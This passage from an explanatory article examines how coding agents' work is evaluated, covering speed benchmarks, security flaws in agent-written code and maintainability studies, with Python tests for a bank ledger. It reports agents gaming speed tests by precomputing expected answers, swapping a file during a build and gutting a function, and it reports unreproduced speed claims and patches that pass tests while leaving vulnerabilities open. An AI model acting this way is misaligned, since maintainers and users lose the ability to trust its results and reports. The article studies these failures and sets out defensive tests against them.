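with no rᵢ allowed below 0.001. Suppose an agent matches the expert on 497 tasks and fails one on which the expert made the program 1,000 times faster. Its score is 498 / (497 + 1,000), or 0.33. For the agents that Chen and colleagues examined, the worst ten tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight. When they raised the lower bound from 0.001 to 0.5 as an experiment, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose to 0.952, and six of the eight agents changed rank. A harsh penalty for failures may still suit a user who can't tolerate a single broken patch.

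The more recent *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) reports results for nine models on its November benchmark of 69 tasks. In 18 of them, an agent speeds up one part of a library after another, and each step succeeds only if the outputs stay correct and the speedup exceeds that of a reference solution. The other 51 involve building, upgrading or migrating software. An agent solves a task only if it succeeds at every step. Across all 69 tasks, not just the 18 on speed, the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved the task in 18.5% of its attempts, and 38 tasks remained unsolved after every model had tried each of them four times.

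Agents often do worse than experts because they stop at the first improvement. On SWE-fficiency, Ma and colleagues found that agents that did worse than the expert typically stopped after 30 to 50 of their 100 allowed actions. The agents also tended to add a cache or a special case where the experts restructured the code.

*PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system meant to correct this. The system first runs a profiler, which measures how much time each part of a program takes, and gives the agent a summary. After each patch, it reruns the relevant tests and the profiler and prompts the agent to continue, up to five times. It then keeps the fastest correct patch. With GPT-5.1, 39.2% of patches matched the expert on GSO, compared with 19.6% for an ordinary agent. On a 100-task sample of SWE-fficiency, 74% did, compared with 26%. The GSO result is better evidence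 that the code is faster in general, because GSO scores patches on workloads the agent hasn't seen.

### Whether the benchmarks measure reliably

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the experts' own improvements hold up on other machines. They ran each improvement three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, all with the same number of processors and amount of memory. They then checked whether it beat the old code every time and whether it still met the benchmark's original rule for accepting it.

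| Benchmark | Experts' patches | Faster than the old code in all 12 runs | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 runs | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% |

SWE-Perf's gains were so small that ordinary noise could hide them, even though its measurements were not especially noisy. The gains are small partly because its figures count only the gain that the statistics support. Chen and colleagues think another likely reason is that SWE-Perf times existing unit tests, which may hardly use the code that the expert improved. Someone who checks a faster `transfer` by timing its three original tests would have the same problem.

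Most of the experts' patches in GSO were still faster on every machine, but not always by the required 20% on every test, so its low number in the fourth column is less worrying than it looks. An owner can avoid such borderline cases by testing on the type of machine that will run the program and by setting a limit well outside the normal variation between measurements.

The study also suggests that repeated attempts can be useful. On 384 of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that remained valid, at least one of ten published agents matched or beat the expert. No single agent did so on that many tasks, and someone has to measure all ten patches to find the best one.

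### Speedups that exist only in the benchmark

A speed target is also a finite test. It is checked by timing the program on particular inputs and a particular machine, so an agent can meet it without making the program faster for users with other inputs or machines.

In *PERFOPT-Bench* (July 2026), Cui, Ma and colleagues gave 12 deliberately slow C programs to seven combinations of a model and an agent product. The largest apparent speedup was 492.8 times, but the largest that survived checking was about 23 times. Some agents had worked out what the benchmark's test program would ask for and produced those answers without doing the work. An agent using GPT-5.5 seemed to make a climate model 110 times faster, but it had substituted a different file during the build. Cui and colleagues discarded that result and reran the other affected tasks under stricter rules. One rule requires a dictionary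 to return values that the program stored, not values computed from the keys.

The GSO team found similar behaviour. In *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, Shetty and Jain (2025) had GPT-5 compare each patch with the expert's and judge whether it gamed the benchmark. On average it flagged 30% of a model's attempts, and 18% of attempts both gamed the benchmark and passed the correctness tests. The prompt, shown on Epoch AI's *GSO* page, included an instruction not to optimise only for the example inputs. According to a copy of the post, only 1% to 5% of attempts gamed the benchmark and still reached 95% of the expert's speedup, the threshold for success.

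Changing the inputs between runs makes such shortcuts harder. While trying to break their own grader, Zeng and colleagues found that caching outputs made an encryption function look 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The timing test had repeated the same inputs, so they changed it to vary the inputs slightly on every call. A ledger test that repeats one batch of transfers from the same starting balances has the same weakness, because a program could save the final balances after the first run and reuse them. The test should therefore vary the amounts and check the whole ledger each time.

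Cui and colleagues point out that tuning a program to the one workload it will ever run can be good engineering. The owner can settle which specialisation is acceptable by stating the range of workloads the program must handle, for example ledgers of 1,000 to 10 million accounts with any pattern of transfers.

An agent can also make code faster by violating other requirements. `transfer` runs faster if it skips the lock and the permission check. In one SWE-fficiency run, an agent had to speed up a function that applies a calculation to each group of rows, and it made the function return the table unchanged. The property-based and concurrency tests therefore have to run on the same version that the owner timed. A limit such as "within 2 seconds" also gives the agent less reason to skip required work than "as fast as possible" does, because extra speed has no further benefit once the code meets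 the limit.

### Agents' speed claims in real projects

Maintainers have to decide whether to believe an agent's claim about performance. In September 2026, Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 performance fixes that six coding agents had submitted to 582 public projects up to October 2025, so the agents are at least a year old. Maintainers had decided on 1,105 of the fixes and accepted 57% of those. They gave no reason for 61% of the rejections and asked for a measurement in only 3%.

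Acceptance depended more on how often the project had merged earlier agent patches than on the evidence in the patch. Projects that had merged at most 40% of those earlier patches accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Patches that reported a measurement were no more likely to be accepted.

The researchers then selected 30 rejected fixes that did report a measurement and managed to run 23. They counted a claim as reproduced if the gain they measured was at least half the gain claimed.

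| Result for the 23 rejected fixes | Number |
|---|---|
| Reproduced | 6 |
| Faster, but by less than half the claimed gain | 4 |
| No measurable change | 5 |
| Slower than before | 6 |
| Crashed | 1 |
| Did not contain the change described | 1 |

One fix made a small database query 80 times slower. Another, in an add-on for the 3D program Blender, made a benchmark 57 times slower, and the agent's own "before" and "after" measurements both came from the same version of the code. These results are rough, because an agent ran each version only three times and had to invent the workload for 16 of the 23 fixes. Some of the claims may hold on workloads it didn't try.

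Accepted fixes had problems too. In a more careful test of 30 of them, with 12 runs of each version at three input sizes, 18 delivered the claimed improvement and three delivered less. The other nine showed no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behavior on inputs that the projects' tests didn't cover. The sample included only fixes that were easy to run in isolation and came with a change to the tests, so the proportions may differ for other fixes.

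Codex added a cache to wavesurfer.js, a library that displays audio, so that zooming would not recalculate the picture each time. The owner merged the fix four minutes later. The new code checks whether the cache holds the current audio but never records which audio it holds, so the program still recalculates everything. Because the pictures are correct, comparing outputs could not show that the patch has no effect.

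Only 11% of the fixes included a performance test or benchmark. Several of the rejected fixes that the researchers ran came with tests that also passed on the old, slow code. A maintainer can catch this by first running a new performance test on the old version, where it should fail. The counting test above meets this standard, since it fails on the version of `transfer` that scans every account and passes on the plain one.

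## Checking what an attacker must not be able to do

The tests of `transfer` have so far used requests that an honest customer might make, but an attacker can send anything the program accepts. Suppose Ann asks the bank to move −100 from her account to Bob's. The careful version of `transfer` allows this because it checks only that the logged-in user owns the source account. Subtracting −100 from her balance adds 100 to it, and adding −100 to Bob's takes 100 away. Ann has stolen 100 from Bob, yet the total stays the same, and if Bob had at least 100, nobody ends up below zero. The property-based tests missed this because they drew only amounts from 1 to 100.

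Most security requirements are prohibitions, such as "nobody can take money from someone else's account", though some are duties, such as keeping a record of every transfer. Unlike the ledger's other prohibitions, the security prohibitions have an adversary looking for an input that breaks them, so it hardly matters how rarely customers would trigger a flaw by chance.

Programmers often write tests by imagining what users will want to do. The plain version of `transfer` has no permission check, but it passes the three original tests because the account's owner makes every transfer in them. It would also pass a thousand more tests of that kind. To expose the missing check, someone has to write a test in which a person without permission requests a transfer.

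### A web framework that passed its tests

Next.js is a widely used framework for building websites, and Vercel, the company that makes it, also hosts them. Cloudflare, a competitor, wanted Next.js sites to run easily on its own network. In February 2026, Faulkner, an engineering manager at Cloudflare, spent a week directing Claude to write a replacement called vinext. His article *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* puts the cost at about $1,100 and describes how he worked. He defined a task, Claude wrote the code and tests, and he merged the result if the test suite passed. If it failed, Claude got the error messages and tried again.

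The suite had more than 1,700 unit tests, which check small parts of a program, and 380 tests that operated a browser. Some of the tests came directly from Next.js's suite. Agents also reviewed the changes. One team was already running vinext on a government site, but Faulkner warned that it was experimental, less than a week old and untested under heavy traffic, and he advised caution about using it for a live site.

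Within days, outsiders reported serious vulnerabilities. Vercel's chief executive, posting as @rauchg, said his company had found seven, two of them critical. Hacktron's *vinext* (2026) reports 45 findings from the company's own AI tool. A researcher confirmed 24 of them by hand and considered four critical. Vercel competes with Cloudflare, and Hacktron sells security testing, so both had something to gain from reporting flaws. But they found some of the same flaws independently, and according to Hacktron, Cloudflare fixed the problems.

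The worst flaws could show one visitor another visitor's data. vinext kept details of the current request in a place that simultaneous requests shared, so one request could pick up another's login. The tests missed this timing bug because they sent only one request at a time. vinext also saved a response meant for one logged-in user and gave it to others. Next.js has a rule that prevents this, but Hacktron reports that the rule grew out of past incidents and appears in neither the Next.js documentation nor its tests.

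Other flaws let visitors reach protected pages without logging in, because the code that checked logins and the code that chose which page to send could interpret the same web address differently. Each piece worked correctly by itself, so a test of either one would pass.

The borrowed tests recorded how Next.js answers ordinary requests. Its developers had also built in protections that no test checked for. The missing tests did little harm while the original code stayed in place, but when a model rewrote the code to satisfy the tests, nothing required it to include the protections.

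People might not have done better in a week. Hacktron considers first versions written by people just as fragile, and older software has flaws too. In May 2026, Vercel and the developers of React, the library beneath Next.js, disclosed a dozen vulnerabilities, some of which let visitors bypass checks. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the latest vinext release had none of them. Cloudflare released vinext 1.0 in September. Its *Next.js applications, powered by Vite* (2026) describes that version as production-ready, with an automated testing pipeline.

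### How often agents write vulnerable code

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents in October on code that had once contained a real vulnerability. The researchers removed the code around each of 150 vulnerabilities and asked the agents to write it again from a description that didn't mention security. They did this at three scales, from single functions to a large part of the project, for a total of 450 tasks. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded.

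The code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, depending on the model. The best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and resisted the attack in only 25.1% of them. The table combines the results of all six models for some kinds of weakness and gives an example of each from a bank.

| Weakness | Example | Worked and resisted the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | Writing past the end of a list of balances | 34.3% |
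| Injection | Running part of a payment message as a command | 23.9% |
| Access control | Letting a stranger move money | 18.3% |
| Requests to forbidden destinations | Fetching a private internal page for a customer | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | Showing the sender the recipient's balance | 0.7% |

The last figure is one success in 144 attempts. Wu and colleagues explain the order by what each defence requires. A careful programmer checks for the end of a list anyway, but even a perfectly careful one can't know which data the bank wants to keep secret, or from whom, unless someone tells them.

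These rates don't apply to ordinary code, because every task came from a place where a developer had already made a mistake, and the researchers favoured difficult tasks. Some models also seemed to reproduce the original code from memory, including its vulnerability.

When Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained about 16 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained one point. The share of working code barely changed. Success rates for information exposure remained among the lowest, since the added sentence didn't specify what to keep secret.

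*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, gave similar results. It collected 105 tasks in which a human developer had introduced a memory vulnerability while adding a feature to a C or C++ project. Agents received the same request and starting code as the developer. The best combination, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote working code in 46.7% of tasks and code that was both correct and secure in 23.8%. The original developers had failed the security part of every task, so these results don't show that agents are worse than people.

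Agents also copy flaws from the code around them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The tasks in each pair differed only in how safe similar code elsewhere in the project was. Agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often, on average, when that code was less safe. Telling them to be careful about security reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The drop was only 3.4 points when agents built web applications next to unrelated insecure ones.

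When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. It is therefore worth asking agents for a separate security review, although this figure covers only code that had a flaw and doesn't show how often agents would report flaws in sound code.

### Repairs that leave the flaw in place

An agent can also be asked to remove a known vulnerability and deliver a patch that passes the tests without doing so. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, call this a silent failure. In September they published a study of seven agent systems on 150 Python tasks, which checked each result at four levels:

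- Level 0: the code has no syntax errors.
- Level 1: it passes the available functional checks.
- Level 2: Bandit, a program that scans Python code for security problems, finds nothing serious.
- Level 3: a score for risky patterns, such as a command built from user input, stays below a threshold.

Of 1,030 usable runs, 252 passed the first two levels but failed at least one of the others. A researcher examined each of these by hand and confirmed 170 silent failures, which fell into three categories:

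- Omission (48.2%): the agent left out a protection the task needed. Often it kept a dangerous call and changed only the code around it, for example by renaming variables.
- Introduction (30.6%): the agent added a new vulnerability, such as a secret key written into the code.
- Inadequacy (21.2%): the agent added a protection that an attacker could get around.

Several systems had a reviewer agent, but it rarely noticed the flaw before the patch was final. The reviewer often checked the code against a plan that an earlier agent had written without any security requirements. All seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a very old model, and the researchers chose tasks to find many kinds of failure, so the percentages don't show how often current agents fail.

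The study also shows how unreliable scanners are. The researcher rejected 82 of the 252 flagged cases, about a third. No one reviewed cases that neither automatic check flagged, so the number of missed flaws is unknown. Level 3 only searched the code for patterns and did not attempt an attack.

Other studies found both kinds of error to be common. Chen and colleagues examined 120 pieces of code that the scanner Semgrep had flagged and judged 11.4% vulnerable, 39.0% risky under certain conditions and 49.6% harmless. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) reports that the scanner CodeQL found the weakness researchers were looking for in 18.46% of samples written by GitHub Copilot, while people who read the samples found it in 73.84%.

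Running a real attack gives firmer evidence of a flaw, but stopping one attack doesn't show that a repair is complete. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, gave 11 agents 213 tasks in C and C++ projects. Each agent received an input that crashed the program and had to fix the vulnerability behind the crash. The researchers then checked each patch in three ways:

1. They ran the original crashing input.
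2. They ran variants of it, which they had found by fuzzing.
3. They ran harmless inputs and the project's unit tests, and compared the results with those of a correct repair.

| Agent | Stopped the original crash | Stopped the variants too | Also kept normal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenHands | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |

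Agents often added a check at the point where the program crashed, even when the mistake was elsewhere. In one example from an earlier benchmark, the compiler for a version of the Ruby language packed a function's arguments wrongly, and the program crashed later when it tried to read them. The agent added a check to one of the routines that read arguments. Similar calls that used another routine still crashed, and others now silently gave wrong answers.

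Shen and colleagues chose vulnerabilities whose cause was away from the crash site, so agents would probably do better on a typical sample. The last check may also reject a few acceptable repairs that behave differently from the reference.

In the ledger example, an agent could respond to a report of Ann's theft by making the bank's website reject negative amounts. The reported request would then fail, but the phone app might still accept it. The repair belongs in `transfer`, which both the website and the app call. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) tested 319 repairs that a Gemini Flash model made to Java vulnerabilities. Of these, 10.3% passed every functional test but remained open to attack. Among repairs of permission flaws, seven out of 20 did.

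### Turning prohibitions into tests

The owner can start by listing who must not be able to do what. This requires knowledge of the bank but not of the code.

| Who | What they must not be able to do | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who isn't logged in | Move any money | Send a request without logging in |
| Eve, another customer | Move money out of Ann's account | Log in as Eve and try |
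| Ann | Take money from Bob | Try unusual amounts, including negative ones |
| Ann | Spend the same 100 twice | Force two of her transfers to overlap |
| Ann | Learn Bob's balance | Compare two runs |
| Any customer | Make the bank too slow for others | Time other people's transfers while one customer sends thousands |

A refusal test makes a forbidden request and checks that it returns an error. It should also check that the ledger is unchanged, because a function could move the money and then return the error. Each refusal test also needs a matching test that a permitted request succeeds, because otherwise a `transfer` that refuses everyone would pass.

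The original rule was that only an account's owner can move money out of it. The permission check applies this rule only to the account named as the source, which is how Ann got around it. It is safer to forbid the result itself, so that no request, whatever it looks like, can make anyone lose money except the person who made it. A property-based test can check this directly. In this test, `log_in` is a helper that sets the current user.

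```python
PEOPLE = ["ann", "bob", "eve"]
people = st.sampled_from(PEOPLE)

@given(people, people, people, st.integers(-1000, 1000))
def test_only_the_caller_can_lose_money(caller, source, target, amount):
    ledger = {"ann": 500, "bob": 500, "eve": 500}
    log_in(caller)
    try:
        transfer(ledger, source, target, amount)
    except (PermissionError, ValueError):
        pass
    for person in PEOPLE:
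        assert person == caller or ledger[person] >= 500
```

The plain version fails as soon as one person moves money out of another's account. The careful version fails too, and the smallest failing case should be Ann transferring −1 to Bob, which moves 1 from his account to hers. Making `transfer` reject negative amounts fixes this. The test found the theft because its generator included callers and amounts that make no sense for an honest customer.

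Some of these tests should also go through the bank's real login page and web addresses. A test that calls `transfer` directly can't detect a flaw like vinext's, where the login check and the page interpreted the visitor's request differently.

### Comparing two runs to find a leak

The rule that Ann must not learn Bob's balance is a case of noninterference, so a test of it has to compare two runs.

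The test below runs the same request twice with different balances for Bob. `app_transfer` stands for the code that produces what the app shows the sender.

```python
def what_ann_sees(bobs_balance, amount):
    ledger = {"ann": 500, "bob": bobs_balance}
    log_in("ann")
    try:
        return app_transfer(ledger, "ann", "bob", amount)
    except Exception as error:
        return repr(error)

secrets = st.integers(0, 1000)

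@given(secrets, secrets, st.integers(-1000, 1000))
def test_ann_learns_nothing_about_bob(first, second, amount):
    assert what_ann_sees(first, amount) == what_ann_sees(second, amount)
```

The app currently shows Ann both balances that `transfer` returns, so the test fails. The smallest failing case should be a transfer of 0, with Bob holding 0 in one run and 1 in the other. Ann sees 500 and 0 in the first run, then 500 and 1 in the second. The fix is to show Ann only her own balance in the app. `transfer` can still return both balances to other parts of the bank's software, so the three original tests still pass.

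The test also compares error messages, which can reveal secrets. Suppose the bank limits account balances to 1,000 and refuses any transfer that would exceed the limit. If it refuses Ann's transfer of 300 to Bob, she learns that Bob has more than 700. Rewording the message wouldn't help, because the refusal itself reveals this. The owner could let the transfer go through and hold the excess separately, or accept the leak and document the exception.

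"Everything Ann sees" has to include everything she could use:

- Later screens matter as well as the first. The test should make the transfer and then open Ann's account statement, in case that shows Bob's balance.
- Other people's visits matter. If Bob opens his own page first in both runs, the test can catch a cache that later gives his page to Ann, as vinext's could.
- Response times can reveal secrets too, but this test ignores them. Checking them requires many measurements of each version, for the same reasons as any other comparison of speed.

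The two runs can differ even when nothing leaks, for example because each receipt includes the current time or a new transaction number. The test has to keep those values the same in both runs.

### Fuzzing, scanning and review

The caller test above is a small fuzzer. A larger one can run for hours and send malformed requests through the website instead of calling one function. Most fuzzers detect only crashes by default, so this one must also check the owner's rules after each request. Starting from a known attack also helps. Shen and colleagues started a fuzzer from the original crashing input for each vulnerability, and in ten minutes it found a median of 33 new inputs that triggered the same flaw, compared with four for a general fuzzer.

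A scanner reads code that no test runs, and it is good at finding known dangerous calls and passwords left in files. It can't flag code that lets Eve move Ann's money unless someone gives it a rule against that. Its warnings mark places to check, and a report with no warnings is weak evidence that the code is safe.

A reviewer, whether a person or an agent, can notice a missing rule or two pieces of code that disagree. The reviewer should get the owner's list and try to break each item on it, since the reviewers in the silent-failure study mostly checked whether the work was complete. Having a different model review the code may also help. In tests by Wu and colleagues, at least one of the six models wrote secure, working code in 44.0% of tasks, while the best single model did so in 25.1%. This suggests that the models miss different problems, although Wu and colleagues did not test them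 as reviewers.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open when it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Test of refusal | One forbidden request succeeds | Other amounts, callers and routes |
| Fuzzing with the owner's rules | A forbidden result on an input nobody thought of | Inputs it didn't generate and results no rule forbids |
| Comparison of two runs | A secret changes what the caller sees | Other secrets, and anything the test didn't compare |
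| Static analysis | A known risky pattern, even in code no test runs | Rules specific to the bank and patterns the scanner lacks |
| Review | A missing rule or a mistaken assumption | Whatever the reviewer overlooked |

When any of these methods finds a real flaw, the owner should keep the attack as a permanent test and ask the agent to explain the cause before it edits anything. The agent should then search the rest of the code for the same mistake. If `transfer` accepted negative amounts, the functions for deposits and refunds may too, and an agent that later adds a new kind of payment could copy the mistake from them.

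## Judging whether the code can be changed later

If several functions each contain their own copy of a faulty check, a programmer has to find and repair every copy, but if they all call one shared function, one repair is enough. The bank's customers can't tell which way the code is written.

Maintainability is how easily and safely people can understand and change code later. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) explains that the ISO 25010 standard for software quality defines it as how effectively and efficiently someone can modify a product to improve it, correct it or adapt it to new needs. Technical debt is programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but make later changes harder.

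Tests of behaviour can't distinguish two programs that behave identically, even if one is much harder to change (see the first section).

### Adding a second currency to two ledgers

Suppose the bank has six functions that take money out of an account, for transfers, cash withdrawals, card payments, standing orders, loan repayments and fees. In one version of the code, all six call this function:

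```python
def take(ledger, account, amount):
    if not 0 <= amount <= ledger[account]:
        raise ValueError("amount not available")
    ledger[account] -= amount
```

In the other version, each of the six contains its own copy of those three lines. Both versions reject the same payments, leave the same balances and take about the same time to run.

The bank then decides to offer dollar accounts. Payment requests still state the amount in euros, so the program has to convert it before taking money from a dollar account. In the version with the shared rule, a programmer edits `take`:

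```python
def take(ledger, account, amount):
    cost = in_account_currency(account, amount)
    if not 0 <= cost <= ledger[account]:
        raise ValueError("amount not available")
    ledger[account] -= cost
```

The other version needs the same edit in six places. Suppose the programmer misses the copy for card payments. A euro is worth 1.10 dollars, and a customer with 105 dollars pays 100 euros by card. The payment should cost 110 dollars, which she doesn't have. But the unedited copy compares 100 with 105, accepts the payment and takes 100 dollars. The existing tests for card payments still pass because they all use euro accounts.

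If a programmer has a 95% chance of updating each copy correctly, independently of the others, the chance of getting all six right is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. About one attempt in four leaves at least one mistake, compared with one in 20 for the shared rule. Both versions need some of the same work, such as converting money paid into dollar accounts and rewriting the test that adds up all the balances.

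Some changes are easier when the rule is copied than when it is shared. If the bank later allows fees to overdraw an account, a programmer with six copies edits only one, whereas a programmer with the shared rule has to add an exception to `take`. Judging maintainability therefore involves predicting which changes will come.

### What static measures can show

A static measure is a number that a tool computes from the code without running it. Common ones are the number of lines, the share of duplicated lines, and cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and so grows with each `if` or loop. They are quick to compute, and the same code always produces the same result. A tool that looks for duplicates could find the six copies of the balance rule if they were identical, but it might miss copies written in different ways.

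Researchers disagree about how well these numbers predict how much work maintenance takes. According to *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022), some studies found that other measures add nothing once size is taken into account. *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (2024) compared several tools with human experts' judgments of which code was maintainable, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.5 is no better than guessing. CodeHealth, a commercial score based on known signs of poor design, reached 0.95, and so did a simple rule based on the number of lines. The average expert reached 0.83. These results show that experts consider large files hard to maintain, but the comparison did not measure how much work it would take to change those files.

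Some evidence suggests that complexity affects how easily people understand code. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (2020) combined about 24,000 evaluations of 427 pieces of code. Cognitive complexity, a measure that penalises nested branches, correlated with how long people took to understand the code and how they rated it. The results were mixed on whether they understood it correctly.

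Size and complexity can also look normal when an agent has written new code for something the project already does. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026) found little difference in size or complexity between agents' and people's contributions to Python projects. For one project, they also used a model to score how closely each new function resembled an existing one in meaning. The highest score in each contribution averaged 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. Reviewers' comments were no more negative about the agents' work than about people's. A high score doesn't prove that a function is redundant, but reviewers can use it to choose which functions to check.

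*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures how code changes as an agent keeps extending it. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages in total. At each stage, the agent receives new requirements and its own earlier code, but no tests and no record of earlier conversations. In one problem, the agent builds a search tool for Python code and later has to make it support other languages, which is much easier if the agent didn't build Python's rules into every part of the tool.

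They tracked two measures. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. To calculate it, they give each function f a mass of

CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

where CC is its cyclomatic complexity and SLOC its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose the ledger's code has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 12, and ten functions of four lines with a complexity of 2. The large function has a mass of 120 and the small ones 4 each, so erosion is 120/160, or 75%.

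Across 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one of Opus 4.7's programs, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 open-source Python projects. That comparison is rough because the agents' programs were different from those projects and the agents added a whole feature at each stage.

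The researchers also tried asking the agent for better code. In one prompt they listed bad habits to avoid, and in another they told it to plan before writing. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study.

| Prompt | Stages that passed every test | Average erosion | Average verbosity | Cost per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
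| Avoid these bad habits | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| Plan first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Both prompts produced cleaner code from the start, but in most cases the code still deteriorated about as fast as it did without them when the agent extended it. Across the three models tested with the prompts, the share of stages that passed every test fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the list of bad habits and 3.6 with planning. The experiment doesn't show whether erosion makes later stages harder, because no stage was repeated with cleaner starting code.

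### What an experienced reviewer can see

A reviewer who knows the program can notice problems that hardly affect any count. In *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, Doernenburg (2026) describes asking an agent to add GitLab support to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows whether automatic builds of software have succeeded. CCMenu already worked with GitHub, a similar service.

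Users can look up public projects on GitLab without logging in, so the access token that identifies them is optional. The agent wrote functions that required one, and the program later failed to compile. When Doernenburg pasted in the error message, the agent changed each call to pass an empty string when there was no token. The program then worked, but this part of the code now used an empty string to mean "no token", while the rest used Swift's way of marking a missing value. Every future call would have needed the same workaround. The right fix was to make the token optional by adding a question mark to its type in the function's declaration.

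The agent also wrote new code to build web addresses in several places, although functions for this already existed. The new code often left out an option that lets tests use a different address. At another point, the agent proposed adding a cache that the program didn't need.

Doernenburg calls his account an anecdote. Windsurf with Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced the token repair, and he found that Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 wrote better code, though still not of high quality. He identifies specific faults and explains why they matter, but his review can't measure how much time developers would have lost to them later.

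*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) presents a benchmark that automates this kind of judgment. It has 21 small C++ codebases, each with a request that a programmer can meet either by using the existing structure or by taking a shortcut. Hidden tests check the behaviour, and a separate hidden check looks for the shortcut. In one task, the program already has code that validates search filters, and the agent must let users type a filter on one line, such as `status=open, priority=3`. A good patch converts the line into the existing format and passes it to the existing code. The shortcut is to write another parser with its own copy of the rules. None of the 23 combinations of model and setup passed this task.

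Of the 483 attempts, 36.2% passed both kinds of check, and another 13.3% passed all the behaviour tests but failed the structural check. The best agents, running GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 12 of the 21 tasks. The success rate was 53.5% on tasks with a single change and 20.6% on tasks with several changes in a row. The agents could read the code but not run it, so they might do better in normal use.

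These checks depend on their designers' opinions about good structure. One task asks for a function that adds numbers of several types, and its check rejects solutions with a separate one-line definition for each type. Many programmers would agree, but four short definitions may do no harm if nobody adds a fifth type.

### Making a later change and seeing what happens

The most direct way to measure maintainability is to have someone change the code. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg and colleagues did this with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. Others then extended that code without AI. Whether the first group had used AI made no significant difference to how long the second group took or to the quality of their work. But the experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were in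 common use.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, ran a similar comparison in June 2026 with agents as the next developers. They used 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks of real projects, including SWE-bench Verified, and processed each one as follows:

1. Remove the contents of the functions involved and have an agent write them again.
2. Keep the new version only if it passes the project's existing tests and doesn't already solve the benchmark's task.
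3. Give the same model the benchmark's task twice, starting from the agent's version and from the developers' original.

The models tested were Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Across the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, success was lower on the agent's code than on the developers' code in 12, higher in three and equal in one. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. Each attempt ran only once, so some of these differences are due to chance. But in 64.3% of the 454 cases where a model succeeded from only one of the two starting points, it succeeded from the developers' code.

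The size and complexity of the rewritten code didn't predict which starting point would do better. Changes the agent had made to input checks or error handling, such as returning an empty value where the original raised an error, were a more useful sign. When the agent had made such a change, the odds that only the developers' version would succeed were 1.83 times as high. An AI judge traced about a fifth of the failures it examined to such a change, and most of the rest remain unexplained.

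These are differences in behaviour that the existing tests missed. Suppose an agent rewrites `take` so that it returns `False` when there isn't enough money, and no test covers refusals. A later function that expects `take` to raise an error would treat the refused payment as made. The code would then look hard to maintain partly because the tests were incomplete.

In October 2026, Pan, Zhang and colleagues examined that gap in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They built 100 sequences of three successive tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempted the later tasks in each sequence twice, starting once from the developers' earlier patches and once from its own. They tested five coding systems, including Claude Code, each with GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

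Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the later tasks when they started from their own code. The table uses a stricter standard that also requires the hidden tests of all earlier tasks to pass.

| State of the agent's own code before the task | Number of comparisons | Success from the developers' code | Success from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
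| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

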